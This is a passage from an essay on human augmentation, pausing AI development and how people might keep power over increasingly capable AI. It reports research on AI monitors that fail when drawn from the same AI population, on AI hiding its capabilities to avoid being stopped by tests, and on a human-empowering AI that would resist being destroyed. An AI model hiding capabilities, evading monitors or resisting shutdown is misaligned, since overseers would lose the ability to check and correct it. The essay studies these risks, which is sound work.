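Most ways of enhancing people would take longer than their supporters expect to have, so many supporters also want AI to slow down. Buterin described any delay as buying time, because in the very long run even a laptop could run a superintelligence. He thought people who wanted a delay should say what they would use the time for.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Amodei was asking competitors as well as his own company to slow down, which makes sense because a company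 that slowed down alone would mostly just fall behind. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* went further, mentioning the option of stopping the laboratories. It said that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has a much more detailed proposal, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) explains. The United States and China would first agree to send all new AI chips, and nearly all existing ones, to data centres that both could inspect. The forecasters think the two countries could track down about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both would then raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. They would spend the following years on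 alignment research and might be ready to hand some powers to AI around 2040.

The plan's designers don't want the pause to last too long, for several reasons:

- The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties often have. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Astral Codex Ten's count.
- One country might use its hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to develop a decisive advantage. The forecasters think this would take somewhat more than a decade.
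- Chips and software would keep improving, until anybody with a university's equipment could build a dangerous AI.
- Delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

Together these reasons suggest finishing within a decade or two, a deadline that would be hard for augmentation to meet. A child whose parents chose her as an embryo in late 2026 would be about 13 in 2040. An interface that took 15 years from 2023 would arrive just in time, but one that took 30 years would be too late. The sceptical commenter thought 30 years was the shortest time possible, even with radical breakthroughs.

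Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also objects to slowing down, arguing that strict limits would require governments to watch and coerce people to an unprecedented degree. It expects people to accept the risks of AI instead, and hopes that a faster fusion of people and machines will help them keep control of the world. Buterin also takes the fear of an all-powerful authority seriously, and suggests exempting any AI that runs on ordinary home computers. This would reassure some critics, but the exemption would cover increasingly capable systems as home computers improved.

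Slowing AI down would also mean going without whatever faster AI would have provided. Astral Codex Ten accepts that holding back technology has usually been a terrible idea, but argues that the slow path would still be very fast by ordinary standards, with a cure for cancer by 2035. That prediction depends on AI being as powerful as the forecasters expect. If AI is much weaker, a pause would delay fewer benefits, but it would also achieve less.

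Even a long pause would help augmentation only if someone used the time to enhance people. Plan A instead assigns the alignment research to AI systems at about the level of human geniuses, working under guard in secure data centres. These systems could start as soon as the pause began, and their owners could run billions of copies. An enhanced human researcher would first have to grow up or recover from surgery, and she could not be copied. But other people might have better reasons to trust her than to trust an AI whose alignment is in question.

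## Keeping power without equal ability, 2025 to 2026

If augmentation can keep people level with AI for only a year or two at a time, it matters a great deal whether they need to be level with it. Most people who hope to keep pace probably care more about having a say in what happens to them than about matching a machine's test scores. This power, or empowerment, can mean how many options a person has or how much influence people have compared with AI, and one can increase while the other decreases.

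### Counting a person's options

In 2005, the researchers Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure options in bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it lets them do something they otherwise couldn't. The measure is the capacity of the channel that runs from a person's actions to what she can later perceive. If each action has one certain result, this comes to

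empowerment = log₂ (number of outcomes she can bring about and tell apart)

If the landlord can plant each of her four fields with rice or beans, she can choose among 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 harvests, which gives her 4 bits. If one field floods and nothing will grow there, she has eight possible harvests and 3 bits. A button that picks her harvest at random would add no bits, because she wouldn't control the result. The measure counts what she could do, so she keeps her 4 bits even if she plants rice everywhere every year.

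Now suppose that ten such landlords own all 40 fields in a valley. Each gets an AI agent that lets her manage six fields instead of four, which raises her from 4 bits to 6. AI systems that nobody in the valley controls then clear and plant another 340 fields. The landlords used to make every planting decision in the valley. Now they make 60 out of 400, or 15 per cent, so together they have a much smaller share of the influence even though each has more options.

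That might not bother them if the new fields didn't affect theirs. But if the AI systems took most of the river's water, the landlords could end up with fewer possible harvests than they started with. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways Bales says people could lose power to AI. AI could dominate them, undermine their power to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. The landlords have begun to lose power in the third way while still getting more of what they want.

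### Giving AI the goal of empowering people

Some researchers have tried to build AI that increases its users' power. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They used a language model to estimate which parts were predictable. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. The study is small, and stopping at the right line of code is a fairly easy case, but it suggests that an assistant can leave decisions to people without annoying them.

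Simply maximising someone's options can go wrong. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that control over things nobody cares about counts as much as control over things that matter. The landlord's agent could take away her choice of crops, which counts as only 4 bits, and offer her 1,024 colour schemes for its reports, which count as 10.

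Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count the goals a person could attain. Their AI wouldn't try to guess which goal she has. It would consider a wide range of possible goals and estimate the chance, *C*, that she would reach each one if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is then

power = log₂ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …)

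If she is certain to get whichever of the 16 harvests she wants, she has 4 bits, as before. If her unreliable agent gives her only an even chance of getting whichever one she wants, she has log₂ (16 × ¼), or 2 bits. The ¼ is the even chance squared, and squaring makes unreliable options count for less.

Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power in a way that protects the weakest. At one setting of their formula, giving three people unlimited power can't make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. They calculate that an AI with this objective would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, would avoid offering too many options, and would make binding promises so that people could plan accordingly. It would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good.

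Heitzig and Potham also warn that such an AI might gain more power than the person it was helping, for example by doing research that only it could understand. They think it is debatable whether this would be a problem if people were gaining power too. In the valley, though, the landlords' share fell in this way while their options grew. Heitzig and Potham have yet to test their objective on large systems with real people.

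Helping one person can also harm another. In the simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that increased its user's empowerment could reduce a bystander's. The landlord's agent would do the same if it diverted a neighbour's stream.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where Claude sometimes wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. The potential for disempowerment increased over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of it. Ellis's programmers preferred the assistant that left them in charge, but a programmer soon finds out when her assistant has misunderstood her, while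 someone who asks for help with a quarrel may not. Companies that follow their customers' ratings could therefore make this problem worse.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose power over their whole society without any AI rebelling. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
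2. People keep them that way partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
3. If AI does this work instead, people lose much of that influence.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
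5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and might even struggle to feed themselves.

The second step is easiest to see in government. States that rely on oil revenue can take less notice of their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also replace police officers, who can refuse orders, with machines. Such a state could still pay everyone a generous income, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labor.

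Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The people in the valley start out relatively disempowered and become absolutely disempowered if the river runs dry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as if it developed by itself while people stood and watched. The account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Yet people organise, resist and change their minds, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict before the AI arrives. His objection seems right, and the forecast is probably too smooth. But some kinds of resistance work only because people are needed. A strike, for example, does much less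 harm to an employer who can replace the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, offers another reply. It argues that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway, that the profits will have to go somewhere, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. This is a reasonable defence of A-corps, but political remedies need citizens with political power, which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

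### When augmentation would make people needed again

Augmentation could interrupt the argument at its third step if it made people worth employing again. They would have to compete on cost as well as ability. Suppose an AI service does a firm's daily accounts for $5, and an augmented accountant does them just as well but needs $200 a day to live on. The firm has no reason to keep her unless she does 40 times as much work in a day or provides something it values that the AI can't. The firm can also run a second copy of the AI tomorrow, while a second accountant would need years of training and her own implant.

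In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) analyses a similar problem as a bargain between people and an AI with goals of its own. If the AI doesn't care about people, it gives them resources only in return for their help. Suppose it could produce 70 per cent as much without them. Their help is then worth at most 30 per cent of all resources to it. If technology has also made resources five times as productive in people's hands, they need only 20 per cent to live as well as they did before AI. A deal that benefits both sides is then possible, though an AI that bargains hard might still leave people with less than 20 per cent. If the AI learns to produce 90 per cent alone, it will offer at most 10 per cent, and people will be worse off than before AI.

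In this model, augmentation could help by making people harder to replace or by reducing what they need to live well, but making them cleverer does neither by itself. Even people who are needed may have little power if they compete with one another. A million accountants with the same implant would bid down their own wages unless they bargained through a union. Mohseni shows that bargaining power belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computer chips.

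People could also bargain by threatening to do damage, for instance by cutting off the electricity. But as the AI's output grows, the same damage destroys a smaller share of it. Mohseni concludes that being needed can give people more time, but that they will eventually depend on the AI caring about them. The model assumes, rather than proves, that AI will stop needing people, and this could be wrong if new work for people keeps appearing.

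### Owners and managers, patients and doctors

Equal ability isn't a general requirement for power, since people often have power over someone more able than they are. A shareholder who can't read a balance sheet, let alone run an airline, can still join other shareholders in voting out the airline's directors. A patient can refuse an operation she couldn't perform.

These arrangements depend on legal penalties, independent checks and results that people can see for themselves. A director who steals from the company can go to prison, and a surgeon who operates without consent can lose her licence. Auditors check a manager's accounts, and another doctor can offer a second opinion. Shareholders notice when their dividends stop, and patients notice if they are still in pain. These safeguards are imperfect, since a fraud can last for years and a patient may not know whether to blame her doctor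 or her disease, but most people would rather rely on them than study medicine.

It is less clear how well they would work with AI. Laws can restrain an AI only if somebody enforces them, and if AI systems do the enforcing, people have to trust those systems instead. Mohseni's model shows how such enforcement could fail. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, while badly behaved ones keep everything and use the extra to multiply. If monitors catch half of the bad systems and take away 30 per cent of what they have, the average penalty is 15 per cent, which outweighs the 10 per cent gained by behaving badly. If the monitors catch only three in ten, the average penalty falls to 9 per cent and the bad systems spread. If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they catch a smaller share of offenders as bad systems spread among them. In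 this example, bad behaviour becomes advantageous again once more than a third of the systems are bad.

People can use a second AI to check the first without being as able as either, just as a patient can get a second doctor's opinion. But two doctors usually have different teachers and patients, while two AI systems may be copies of one model or may have learned from much the same text, so they could easily make the same mistake. A second opinion would be more useful if it came from a different company's system that hadn't seen the first answer.

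Visible results are probably the most reliable support for short, simple jobs. The landlord can see for herself whether the rice has come up. Such results help much less with advice about a pension she will draw in 30 years, or when the AI that did the work also writes the report on it. Tests of AI can mislead people too. If tests stop every system found to be highly capable, even a well-meaning system has a reason to hide what it can do, according to Mohseni.

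Doctors and managers also have human rivals of about equal ability, some of whom work for patients and shareholders. If AI gets far enough ahead, nobody will be able to check it on other people's behalf without help from AI. Augmentation might be useful here even if most people never had it, because a few augmented auditors could check machines for everyone, for as long as they kept up.

Owning the machines may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

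### AI representatives and tools for reasoning

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could have AI delegates that represent their interests and are fast enough to compete with other AI. The landlord's delegate might read a 900-page bill on water rights and negotiate with thousands of other delegates overnight. She could have some influence over the result without being as capable as any of them.

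How much influence a person keeps may depend on how good her AI agent is. In the experiments of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained on behalf of buyers and sellers, and buyers with a weaker agent paid roughly 2 per cent more. On a $30,000 car that is $600, and a poorer person with a weaker agent would pay similar penalties again and again. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that such patterns will be hard to change once established. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. It also predicts that agents will give people more power against online platforms.

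Equally good delegates would make bargaining between people fairer, but they wouldn't necessarily help people direct AI. A delegate is more able than its client, so the client needs some way to check and dismiss it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI sets the pace of business, people will need still more AI to keep up, and their oversight will weaken. A delegate might still serve a client who understood very little of what it did, as a good lawyer serves a small child. That would protect the client's interests, but it would be a stretch to say that the client's own choices determined what happened.

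Other software could help people make decisions themselves. In a conditional prediction market, for example, traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy and if it doesn't, and voters can compare the two forecasts. Another program might find points on which opponents already agree. These tools don't require surgery or waiting for a new generation, so people could have them much sooner than most kinds of augmentation. But people would still need time to think, and a tool that helps citizens cooperate could also help a cartel fix prices. Knowing which policy is best also doesn't give people the power to adopt it.

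### Equal ability may not be enough

For centuries, women were as able as men but could not vote. Equal ability therefore doesn't guarantee power, and augmented people could also lack power even if their augmentation worked perfectly.

Suppose the landlord gets an implant that lets her match any AI. She would then depend on the company that maintains it, like the blind people whose implant makers have closed, and she couldn't replace it as easily as a chatbot. If the company went bankrupt or switched off the service in planting season, she might have fewer options than before the implant, because she would have let her experienced planters go long before.

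Counting the landlord's options on an ordinary day would miss this risk, so a better measure would also count what she could still do if the supplier withdrew. Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar for their AI. It would have to assume a small chance that it would start to act randomly or even against people's power, and this assumption would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. The landlord could also protect herself by using two suppliers or running a program on her own computer, and a government could require companies to arrange for the upkeep of their implants before closing.

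Augmentation might also give a few people power over everyone else, as Butler expected of wealth. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls something AI needs stays better off than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about its members, until the AI can do almost everything alone. Everyone else starts to depend on the AI caring about them much earlier. An augmented minority could be such a group if nobody else could do its work. Its members might treat other people well, as good doctors treat their patients, but other people would need laws, rivals and visible results to make sure they did. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the main issue is how much power a technology gives to its users or to itself. He thinks augmentation might help against an AI that had escaped human control, but could also create new opportunities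 for misuse.

People outside the minority would be under pressure to join it, like the lawyers in the earlier example whose firm promotes whoever produces the most. If ten of them compete for one promotion and only one has an implant, she will probably win. If all ten have brain surgery to get implants, each is back to one chance in ten. The operations aren't necessarily a waste, since the lawyers' clients may well get better advice. The ten could agree to do without implants, but they would also need every firm that competes for their clients to agree.
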